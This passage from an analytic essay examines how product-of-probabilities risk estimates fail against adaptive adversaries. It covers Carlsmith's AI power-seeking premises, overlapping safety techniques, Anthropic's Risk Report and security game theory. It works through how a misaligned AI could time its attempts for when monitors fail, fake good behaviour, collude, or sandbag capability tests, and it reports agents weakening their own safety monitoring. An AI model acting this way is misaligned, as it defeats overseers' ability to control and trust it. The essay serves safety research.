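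The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed the same report and reached 30% from the same six premises. Lifland worries that the premises lead readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, escaping control, when safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys such a system. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%, which would seem overconfident to someone picturing a single developer. Lifland would rather start by considering the stable, safe situations that people could aim for. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many unrelated dangers.

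### The superforecasters' answers

The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their median answers with the original estimates. The table also includes the other two sets of estimates.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters |
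|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 30% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. They put disempowerment at 5%, which makes their product eight times smaller than it would be with his 40%. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise because he regards it as largely a question of ethics. With his 95% for that premise, their product would be 0.5%.

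The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole chain was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people assign two premises probabilities of 20% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 90% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. The three people's own products are 4%, 18% and 18%, so the median product is 18%. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing each forecaster's product with the same person's direct estimate. Good Judgment's survey included a question about this difference.

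Small changes in definition also matter. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same year. These answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, though Carlsmith questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap. Using the lower figure for the first premise and changing nothing else would halve the product.

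The results made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He still did not adopt the lower numbers, because the reviewers' arguments had not persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to settle.

### Correlated opinions

Froolow collected many people's answers to Carlsmith's premises, picked a random respondent's answer to each premise, and multiplied the answers, so one product might mix the views of six people. The mean of these products was about 9.6%. After a reader raised the problem of correlation, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, and the mean rose to about 17.3%. The SaferAI model of cyber attacks also keeps each expert's answers together, because people who give a high answer to one question may give high answers to others, in which case mixing answers from different people lowers the average product.

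Correlation probably does not explain the whole rise in Froolow's survey. The geometric mean of the products also rose, from 1.6% to 2.3%, and correlation cannot change a geometric mean. A geometric mean is calculated by averaging logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts vary together. Some answers were missing from the survey, so the two calculations may have given different weight to different people. The geometric mean rose by a factor of about 1.4 and the ordinary mean by about 1.8, which suggests that the missing answers account for a good part of the change.

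Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why the answers are correlated. If people think the premises share a real cause, mixing the answers discards that knowledge. If some people are pessimistic about every question, keeping their answers together preserves a bias. In both cases, the correlation is between opinions, so it would exist even if AI systems could not respond to anything, and measuring it does not show how a misaligned system would respond.

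### Premises that depend on the system's choices

The first two premises are mostly about what people can and want to build, and the sixth is about how bad the outcome would be. A misaligned system could affect the other three. Alignment difficulty depends mainly on technical facts, but whether a dangerous system looks attractive to deploy depends partly on how it behaves in tests. High-impact failures depend on when a deployed system seeks power, and disempowerment depends on the methods it uses and how people respond.

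A system that can choose its moment may succeed more often than the average occasion would suggest. Let S be the chance that an attempt would succeed on a given occasion, and let A be 1 if the system makes an attempt on that occasion and 0 if it does not. Then:

Success rate of attempts = E[S] + Cov(S,A) / P(A)

Here E[S] is the average chance of success over all occasions, and P(A) is the share of occasions on which the system makes an attempt. If it makes attempts at random, the covariance is zero and they succeed at the average rate. If it makes attempts more often when its chances are good, the covariance is positive and they succeed more often than average.

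For example, suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success on 5% of occasions, perhaps because a monitor has broken down, and a 1% chance on the rest. The average chance of success is about 4%. A system that recognises the good occasions and acts only on those succeeds 60% of the time. If it spots only 80% of the good occasions and mistakes 10% of the bad ones for good, about 18% of its attempts still succeed.

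Timing matters even more if people shut the system down after a failed attempt. A system that acts on the first occasion then has about a 4% chance of ever succeeding, while one that waits for a good occasion has a 60% chance, provided it stays in use long enough. But developers may replace the system while it waits. If there were a 10% chance of replacement after each bad occasion, the system would have a 34% chance of reaching a good one and a 21% chance of succeeding overall. Replacement would offer less protection if the successor had the same goals and could also wait.

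An analyst who used visible incidents to estimate the chance of disempowerment would mostly be observing systems that had acted too early. In his fourth and fifth premises, Carlsmith assigns a 65% chance to high-impact failures and a 40% chance that such failures lead to disempowerment, which multiply to 26%. If systems became more selective about when to act, the first figure might fall to 45% while the second rose to 70%, and the product would be 31.5%. An analyst who noticed that failures had become less likely but kept the old 40% would report 18% and wrongly think the danger had fallen.

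People adapt too, and their reaction to early failures could make disempowerment less likely. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone regains control. He would expect research bans and intense international coordination to follow, and points to the public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares expects people to waste most warnings. For example, he did not expect the coronavirus pandemic to end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He concedes that Carlsmith's scenario might be shocking enough to make people act, but thinks the scenario is unlikely because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

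This disagreement directly affects the fifth premise. A low estimate is easier to defend if disasters come early enough for people to learn from them, and a system that waited until it was likely to succeed would cause fewer of these early disasters.

### Safeguards that share weaknesses

Developers hope to stop a misaligned system with several layers of protection, but extra layers don't help if all the layers always fail together. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques and set out which weaknesses the techniques might share.

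Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. A developer can train a model on people's ratings of its answers (human feedback), on another AI model's ratings (AI feedback), or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined results to train a stronger one. Representation engineering adjusts the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

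| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Systems start to fake good behaviour early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
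| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

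The three techniques that are easiest to use share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because only the last condition clearly threatens both. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but both are expensive enough that companies might not use them.

Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard techniques together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment shows that safeguards can fail together, but not how often they would do so by accident.

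Even a partly shared weakness would matter. Under the beta-factor model, if each of ten techniques failed 10% of the time, and half of those failures came from a single condition that defeats all of them, all ten would fail together 5% of the time.

Nobody can calculate such a figure from the table alone. An entry means that a condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure, but it doesn't give the probability of the condition or how often the technique would then fail. Dung and Mai filled in the entries by judgement, call the analysis exploratory, and leave out monitoring and safety testing. Some entries are also doubtful. According to the table, iterated amplification has no problems with deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both. A developer also might not be able to use all seven techniques at once, since some assume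 very different ways of building an AI system.

Only some of these conditions would involve an adversary. A system might fake good behaviour or collude because people are checking it. A sudden jump in ability could defeat several safeguards even if the system weren't trying to evade them, just as a power cut can disable several alarms at once.

Even if safeguards fail independently, multiplying their failure rates may understate the risk from a system that can choose when to act. If three safeguards each fail independently on 10% of occasions, all three fail together on one occasion in 1,000. Over 1,000 occasions, there is a 63% chance that this happens at least once. A system that could not tell when all three were down would fail in 999 of 1,000 attempts, but one that could tell could wait until then to act. It might also make the safeguards fail itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported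 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

### An argument that rests on capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a product argument about the company's own AI models. It multiplies terms that roughly represent how likely misalignment is, how much harm it could cause, and how likely safeguards are to fail. It does this separately for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so the argument for the known kind depends on low potential harm and good safeguards. For unknown misalignment in most situations, the argument depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely, since Anthropic describes the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

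Several terms assume that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. If the models had these capabilities, the absence of observed misbehaviour would be weak evidence that they were aligned, and monitoring would be less likely to catch them. Suppose three terms are each 5% without covert capabilities and 50% with them, and the chance that the models have them is 5%. Multiplying the average terms gives a risk of 0.04%, but the true figure is 0.64%, about 17 times as high. Nearly all the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the models have covert capabilities, as it did with the one highly capable attacker in ten. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities than expected among the limitations of its assessment.

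METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but did not.

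An argument from limited capability holds no matter how strongly the risk factors are correlated. If there is only a 1% chance that a model has the abilities a catastrophe would require, the chance of the catastrophe cannot exceed 1%. METR's reviewers could therefore distrust much of Anthropic's reasoning about alignment and monitoring and still agree with its conclusion.

But the capability factor is hard to measure if the model is an adversary, because the model could deliberately do badly in tests. Jurkovic and colleagues also judged particular models at a particular time. For a more capable successor, the 1% might become 50%. A low risk estimate would then have to come from alignment training and safeguards, which they were less confident about.

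## Worst-case and game-theoretic corrections

The argument from limited capability relies on the fact that the probability of several events all happening cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. This holds however the events are related, so it is the correction to a product estimate that requires the fewest assumptions. Other corrections assume something about what attracts the adversary, what it wants, how it reasons or what resources it has. These assumptions allow more precise estimates, but any of them may be false.

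### Bounds for unknown dependence

The rule is one of a pair of limits that carry the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If an analyst knows the marginal probabilities of n events but nothing about their dependence, then:

P(all n happen) ≤ the smallest marginal

P(all n happen) ≥ the sum of the marginals − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative

If each of three stages fails in 10% of attempts, at least one fails in no more than 30%, so the lower limit for all three succeeding is 70%. The upper limit is 90%, and multiplying the three success rates gives 72.9%.

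If three layers of protection each fail against 10% of attacks, all three could fail together against anywhere from 0 to 10% of attacks. That range includes both the simple product, 0.1%, and the 7.3% from the earlier example with one highly capable attacker in ten. A developer who needs joint failure to stay below 1% therefore needs evidence about how the layers' failures depend on each other. Testing two of the layers against the same attacks would provide some. If those two fail together against 2% of attacks, all three can fail together against at most 2%.

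The limits are very wide for long chains. If each of twenty stages has a 50% chance, multiplying gives about one in a million, but without information about dependence the true probability could be anything up to 50%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses worst-case limits of this kind to monitor AI agents. Before an agent sends a file, the monitor calculates the highest possible probability that the file contains confidential data, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. In the paper's example, an agent runs file A through a redaction tool, adds file B and emails the result to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1.

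If the events are independent, confidential data from A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the email contains confidential data with probability 1 − 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is confidential, so confidential data from A survives with probability 0.1. If that also never happens when B is confidential, the email contains confidential data with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks anything at 30% or above would stop the email under the worst-case calculation but not under the independent one.

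Repeating a step can widen the gap between the multiplied estimate and the actual risk. If a redaction tool has a 10% failure rate, running it twice would cut the rate to 1% if the passes failed independently. But the rate could stay at 10%, because the second pass may miss exactly what the first one missed.

An exact worst-case calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that tracks facts only singly and in pairs, and they prove that it never falls below the exact worst case. They tested it on recorded agent tasks from two benchmarks, at three thresholds. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was too high, and fewer than 2% of its blocks were unnecessary. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of those actions in one benchmark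 and 79% to 92% in the other. The approximation took about a quarter of a second on average.

These results show that the approximation is accurate, not that it prevents leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random, and they counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was too high, whether or not it would have leaked anything. They also left out the more complicated tasks, for which they could not calculate the exact answer.

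The method's main drawback is excessive caution. If an agent merges ten files that each have a 10% chance of being confidential, the worst-case risk is 100%. The risk is 65% if the files are independent and 10% if they are always confidential together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can rise towards 100% on long tasks. Information about dependence reduces this problem. When they specified that all the files tended to be confidential together, 98% of their method's blocks were justified at the strictest threshold, compared with 61% for the simulation that assumed independence.

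Fréchet's upper limits also hold against an adaptive adversary only if each tool's own failure rate doesn't rise. In the earlier example of two detectors with different blind spots and a rare third kind of attack, each detector missed 10.8% of the attacks on record, so at most 10.8% could get past both. When attackers switched entirely to the third kind, each detector missed half of the attacks, and 25% got past both. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers may know how often a tool fails but cannot make it fail more often, for instance because it reads only trusted files. They don't test this assumption. A redaction tool that fails on 10% of ordinary documents might fail on nearly every document that an attacker has written to defeat it.

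### Threat that depends on attractiveness

The next correction lets the threat change with the defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, keep the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but calculate the threat from how attractive each attack looks to the attacker. They start with the attacker's expected gain:

U = chance of success × gain − chance of failure × loss from failure − cost

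The analyst sets any negative U to zero and multiplies U by the chance that the attacker knows about the option, so a little-known entrance attracts fewer attacks. Each option's share of attacks is its adjusted U divided by the sum of adjusted U over all the options. Multiplying this share by a baseline number of attacks per year gives the threat. Like quantal response, the rule assigns more attacks to better options without assigning all of them to the best one.

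In an invented example, McGill and colleagues consider bomb attacks on a tank at a chemical plant. Attackers can arrive on foot by three routes, drive through the main gate, or use a manned or unmanned aircraft. The risk starts at $18,899 a year. Better access control in one zone raises it to $19,003, and better detection in another raises it to $19,248. Both measures mostly hinder attackers on foot, so more attackers choose a vehicle bomb, which does much more damage. Vehicle barriers cut the risk to $2,935.

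In a smaller example, a safeguard increases the average loss. If one attack has an expected loss of 100 and another 20, the rule assigns them 5/6 and 1/6 of attacks, for an average loss of 86.7. Blocking the weaker attack shifts all attacks to the stronger one and raises the average to 100. An analyst who assumed the attack shares stayed fixed would expect the average to fall to 83.3. When the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, as in both examples, slightly hardening an option raises the average loss if that option's expected loss is less than half the average.

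This result depends on the number of attacks staying the same. If the people who would have used the weaker attack gave up instead, blocking it would reduce the risk. McGill and colleagues recognise that their baseline attack rate is very hard to estimate and is also likely to change as attackers shift between types of attack.

They suggest setting the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss when the attacker's goals are unknown. This assumes an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, knows the defences perfectly, does not expect to survive and has negligible costs. They argue that the resulting figure is an upper bound on the risk, but in the example with losses of 100 and 20, an attacker who always chose the better option would cause a loss of 100, more than the supposed bound of 86.7. An attacker who merely overestimated the stronger attack would also exceed it.

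### Moving first against a best response

A Stackelberg game replaces the fixed shares with a choice. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and chooses the best response. In a security game the leader is usually the defender, who works out what the attacker would do against each possible defence and picks the one that leads to the smallest loss. This is the two-level optimisation that Cox recommended in place of the TVC formula.

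To compare the two approaches, take two targets worth 100 and 60, each with hardness 5. The attacker has 10 units of effort and can strike only one target, with the contest formula used for the thief:

P(success) = 10 / (10 + hardness)

The defender has 10 units of hardness to add. Without them, the attacker would choose the first target, and the expected loss would be 66.7. An analyst who assumes a fixed threat guesses each target's share of attacks and divides the 10 units to minimise the average loss. The table compares two such guesses with the solution of the game.

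| Basis for the decision | Added to first target | Predicted loss | Loss after best response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed threat, 20:80 | 0.7 | 32.5 | 63.7 |
| Fixed threat, 50:50 | 7.5 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| Stackelberg game | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The 20:80 guess puts almost all the defence on the less valuable target. The analyst expects this to cut the average loss from 45.3 to 32.5, but the attacker strikes the first target and the 10 units barely reduce the loss. With the 50:50 guess, the loss is only 11% above the best possible result. Any guess that assigns at least 62.5% of attacks to the first target leads to the same division of the defence as the game-theoretic solution, so a wrong threat estimate can still lead to the right decision.

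This could mislead an analyst who relied on attack records. If the attacker has always struck the first target, the analyst would estimate the threat to the two targets at 100:0 and would allocate 10 units correctly. With 20 units, the analyst would still put everything on the first target and predict a loss of 28.6. The attacker would move to the second target, where the expected loss is 40, so the last 10 units would not reduce the loss. The game solution puts 16.25 units on the first target and 3.75 on the second, which makes the expected loss 32 at either one.

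In a game, the defender can also randomise. Suppose one guard can fully protect either of the original targets, and an attack on the other always succeeds. If the guard always stays at the first target, the attacker can hit the second for a loss of 60. If the guard chooses a target at random, with a 62.5% chance of choosing the first, the expected loss is 37.5 whichever target the attacker picks. Even an attacker who has learned these percentages from months of watching cannot tell where the guard will be tomorrow.

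Defenders rarely know an attacker's goals. In the example with 10 units of hardness, the game's answer still keeps the expected loss at 40, whichever target the attacker chooses. But if the attacker cared only about the second target, perhaps for symbolic reasons, a defender who knew this could put all 10 units there and reduce the loss to 24.

The guarantee disappears when the defender relies on a particular estimate of the attacker's preferences. The schedule for perfect attackers lost points this way in the experiment with eight gates. Standard game theory often assumes common knowledge, meaning each side knows the other's options and payoffs, knows that the other side knows its own, and so on. A terrorist group and a government are unlikely to know this much about each other.

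A cap on losses also holds only for the attacks in the model. With 20 units of effort instead of 10, the attacker could raise the loss at the first target from 40 to 57. An attack on a third target that the defender had overlooked could cause an even larger loss.

Large games are also hard to solve. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 sites, with at most one at each site. Programmers can often avoid listing every combination, but complicated routes, several kinds of attacker or many rounds of reactions can still make an exact solution impractical.

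### Defender, attacker, defender

Some defensive decisions come after the attack, such as whether to distribute medicine. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, model bioterrorism as three sets of decisions, in which the defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does.

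The analyst solves such a model backwards, first finding the defender's best response to each possible attack, then finding the attacker's best choice given that response, and finally choosing the investment. The analyst still multiplies conditional probabilities along each branch, but the attacker's choice depends on the investment, unlike in the event tree that DHS used in 2006, where it had a fixed probability.

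The earlier example of two biological agents and a vaccine against agent A shows why this matters if we add a second option, a network of detectors that would spot either agent in time with probability 0.6. After an alarm, the government could hand out drugs that halve the deaths. The detectors would reduce expected deaths from 1,000 to 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700 for A, and from 800 to 560 for B.

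| Investment | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Average with a fixed 60:40 threat | Attacker picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 100 | 800 | 380 | 800 |
| Detectors | 700 | 560 | 644 | 700 |

With a fixed threat, the vaccine looks much better than the detectors. If the attacker can respond, the detectors are better because they work against both agents. Wrongly assuming a fixed threat therefore changes the decision as well as the estimated benefit.

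Parnell and colleagues demonstrated their model with invented data, so their example shows how to do the calculation but not whether real attackers would behave as predicted. The choice of the best defense can depend heavily on what the attacker is able to do. If the group could make only agent A, the vaccine would cut deaths to 100, while the detectors would cut them only to 700. If the chance of this is above one in seven, the vaccine becomes the better investment on average.

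Jason Merrick and Gregory Parnell compared several such methods in 2011, using the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material as their example. They found that experts struggle to judge the probabilities of an attacker's choices directly, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Methods that explicitly model the attacker's decisions break this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk changes with the defence. Merrick and Parnell compared what each method assumes and reveals, but did not measure which one predicts attacks best.

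### Probabilities for the attacker's goals

In 2009, David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs. For each possible defence, the defender works out which attack each kind of attacker would choose. The probability of an attack is then the total probability of the kinds of attacker that would choose it, so each defence has its own threat estimate.

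In the bioterrorism example, suppose the defender sees a 20% chance that the group can make only agent A and an 80% chance that it can make both agents and will choose the deadlier one. With the vaccine, the group uses A with 20% probability and B with 80%, for an average of 660 deaths. With the detectors, it always uses A, for 700 deaths, so the vaccine is slightly better. If the chance that the group can make only A were 10%, the vaccine's average would rise to 730 deaths and the detectors would be better.

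Experts still have to supply uncertain numbers, as they did for the 2006 assessment, but they now estimate a group's goals and abilities instead of its actions. These estimates are easier to reuse when defenses change. For example, buying a vaccine may well change whether a group chooses agent B, but it probably won't change whether the group knows how to make it.

The method also shows when a fixed threat is reasonable. Suppose half of all attackers on the targets worth 100 and 60 want to do as much damage as possible, while the other half care only about the second target. The threat then stays at 50:50 for any division of the 10 units that adds less than 10 to the first target. The fixed-threat calculation therefore gives the best division, 7.5 units on the first target, and correctly predicts an average loss of 39.4. The same 50:50 record would be misleading if the attackers were almost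 indifferent between the targets and would abandon either one after a small change.

The cautious game solution has an average loss of 40, and knowing the attackers' goals lowers this by only 0.6. If the analyst were wrong and every attacker wanted maximum damage, the loss from the 50:50 plan would be 44.4. A defender who was unsure about the attackers' goals might reasonably accept the extra 0.6 and choose the cautious solution.

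Adversarial risk analysis takes only the defender's point of view, so it does not need common knowledge. But the defender still has to represent how the attacker reasons, and the attacker may be trying to predict the defender. An analyst might start with an attacker who ignores the defender's reasoning, then consider one who expects the defender to prepare for such an attacker, and so on. Each extra level needs more judgements about what one side believes the other believes. The analyst has to stop at some level, and that choice may change the recommended defence.

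### Charging the adversary for each change

Instead of listing possible attackers, a robust model starts with one set of probabilities and lets an adversary change them at a cost. Small changes are cheap and large ones are expensive. Nagaraj and Lee, whose product model of harm from AI agents treated the proportion of attacks as fixed, make the attacker a player in a later chapter. In one version, the attacker turns the original probabilities P into new ones, Q, and the robust risk is:

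Robust risk = the largest possible value of (average loss under Q − D(Q‖P) / δ)

D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far Q is from P. It is zero if the attacker changes nothing. The number δ represents the attacker's budget, and a larger δ makes every change cheaper. A known mathematical result gives the answer directly, with X as the loss and E as the average under the original probabilities:

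Robust risk = (1/δ) × ln E[e^(δX)]

For illustration, take a 1% chance of losing $100 million, with X measured in units of $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million.

| Attacker's budget (δ) | Chance of the loss that the attacker chooses | Average loss after the change | Robust risk, after subtracting the attacker's cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near 0 | 1% | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 1 | 2.7% | $2.7 million | $1.7 million |
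| 3 | 16.9% | $16.9 million | $5.8 million |
| 5 | 60.0% | $60.0 million | $18.1 million |
| 10 | 99.6% | $99.6 million | $54.0 million |

The robust risk is the ordinary product estimate when the budget is almost zero, and it approaches the worst case, the full $100 million, as the budget grows without limit. But the defender has to choose δ, and few defenders could say which value describes their attackers, even though going from 3 to 5 triples the result.

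Nagaraj and Lee treat the last column as the defender's risk and show that the penalty in a robust model can represent what an attack costs the attacker. This gives a practical meaning to a formula that analysts often choose for mathematical convenience. But the attacker's cost does not reduce the defender's loss. If an attacker with a budget of 3 raised the chance of the loss to 16.9%, the defender would lose $16.9 million on average, not $5.8 million. The robust risk is useful for comparing defences, but it is too low as a forecast of the damage from such an attack.

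The robust risk can also be infinite if the loss has no upper limit and very large losses are not rare enough, because the attacker can then always gain by making them more likely. A firm limit on what an AI agent can do, such as a maximum payment, makes the risk finite again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a robust estimate for such losses is meaningless without this kind of prevention.

### How an attacker chooses among AI agents

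Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker who can hit either one company or an AI model that many companies share. The shared model is harder to attack and more likely to provoke retaliation, but the harm grows with the number of companies using it, so above some number the model becomes the better target. In their illustration, this happens at 36 companies for an attacker who wants profit and fears punishment, but at only 5 for one who mainly wants to cause disruption.

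If the attacker tries harder as the prize grows, adding companies also raises the probability of an attack. Nagaraj and Lee measure the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. With a fixed 3% chance of attack, this harm is 0.75 on their scale for any number of agents. When the attacker responds to the size of the prize, it rises from 0.16 with one agent to 1.15 with 100, passing 0.75 at 60 agents. Assuming a fixed threat therefore overestimates the harm for a small group of agents and underestimates it for a large one.

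They next study an attacker who divides a fixed effort between methods that monitoring can detect and methods that it can't. As spending on detection increases, the share of effort on undetectable methods rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm from those methods rises from 0.15 to 0.40. They say that detection adds to the most serious risks.

Nagaraj and Lee's numbers support a more favourable view of detection, because harm through detectable methods falls from 0.93 to almost nothing and total harm falls from 1.08 to 0.40. The extra detection makes matters worse only if a unit of harm through undetectable methods counts as at least 3.7 units of harm through detectable ones. It might, since Nagaraj and Lee have irreversible disasters in mind, but the shift in attackers' effort does not prove it. In the model, attackers always use all their effort, so none give up when detection improves.

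Prevention works differently because it removes something the attacker could exploit, such as an agent's permission to make large transfers. In their model, removing half of the dangerous opportunities also halves the effort attackers devote to them. The rate of disasters therefore falls by 75%, whereas an analyst who assumed fixed effort would predict 50%. The product estimate understates the benefit, as it did for the barriers that discouraged half of a site's attackers.

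Nagaraj and Lee then ask how a defender should divide a budget between detection and prevention. They conclude that a defender facing a sufficiently capable attacker should spend nothing on detection. In their example, the total risk is 2.65 if half the budget goes to detection and 1.50 if it all goes to prevention. This result follows partly from their assumption that detection reduces only ordinary harm and prevention reduces only disasters. Doubling the budget raises the attacker capability at which detection is no longer worth funding from about 2.5 to 18 on their scale, so a well-funded defender should keep some detection in many cases where a poorer one should not.

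They do not claim that their numbers describe real attackers. Past incidents may not help much in estimating those numbers, because most come from criminals who want money and avoid the most heavily defended targets. A rare attacker who wanted to disrupt the financial system would behave differently and could cause most of the worst losses.

### Independence inside a game

A game can model the attacker's choices carefully and still multiply probabilities as if they were independent. For example, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an AI company must decide when to release a model that can find software flaws. The company moves first and can give the model to defenders some weeks before everyone else. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws.

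The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program to exploit it, or work backwards from the released patch. Each side can attempt one step a week, and each attempt succeeds independently with a fixed probability. Landolt and colleagues had an AI model play five security experts and estimate these probabilities from benchmark results.

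For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that selected partners received early, the panel estimated a weekly chance of 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. The average waits add up to about 7 weeks for an attacker to produce an exploit and about 10 weeks for a defender to release a patch. An attacker limited to the previous model would need nearly 12 weeks, so early access lets the average defender finish first. With two flaws to fix, the best plan in the mathematical model is 24 weeks of early access, which cuts attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week.

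These results assume independent trials and could change without that assumption. If every flaw gives the attacker an independent 26% chance of success each week, the attacker fails for eight weeks in a row only 9% of the time. If instead half the flaws are easy, with a 50% weekly chance, and half are hard, with a 2% chance, the average chance in the first week is still 26%, but the attacker fails for eight weeks 43% of the time. An early failure means that the flaw is probably hard, just as beating one safeguard meant that an attacker was probably capable. The defender may also find some flaws easy and others hard, so it is unclear whether the best early-access period would be longer or shorter.

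Landolt and colleagues tested their conclusion by repeatedly drawing the uncertain probabilities at random. Early access was best in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which models they compared. But they drew each probability independently, although all the estimates came from the same simulated panel. If the panel was too optimistic about AI in general, all the estimates would be too high together, and independent draws would rarely cover that case.

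The game also makes the deliberately cautious assumption that the attacker wants only to cause damage and ignores costs, which raises the predicted harm. But it favors the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and this lowers the predicted harm. The researchers considered no more than three flaws at once because the number of possible situations grows so fast. The model includes only one AI company, so an attacker cannot get a similar system from a competitor during the weeks of early access.

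### Evidence from use

Landolt and colleagues describe Stackelberg security games as already deployed at scale for allocating defensive resources. Deployment shows that organisations find the games practical, but not that the games reduce losses. Serious attacks are usually too rare to test that with a simple comparison of attacks before and after deployment.

The experiments with online players and former intelligence personnel give more direct evidence, but only that game models that allow for human mistakes usually do better than those that assume perfect attackers. No defender in the experiments divided resources according to a TVC score, so they cannot show how much either kind of model improves on multiplied risk estimates.

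A fair field test would randomly assign areas to the two methods, with the same budget in each. The areas would have to be large enough to include the places where attackers might go next, because when one Italian bank had guards, many robbers went to nearby branches instead. Researchers would also have to count other kinds of attack and the harm from each. Such a test is more feasible for bank robbery or payment fraud, where attacks are common, than for bioterrorism.
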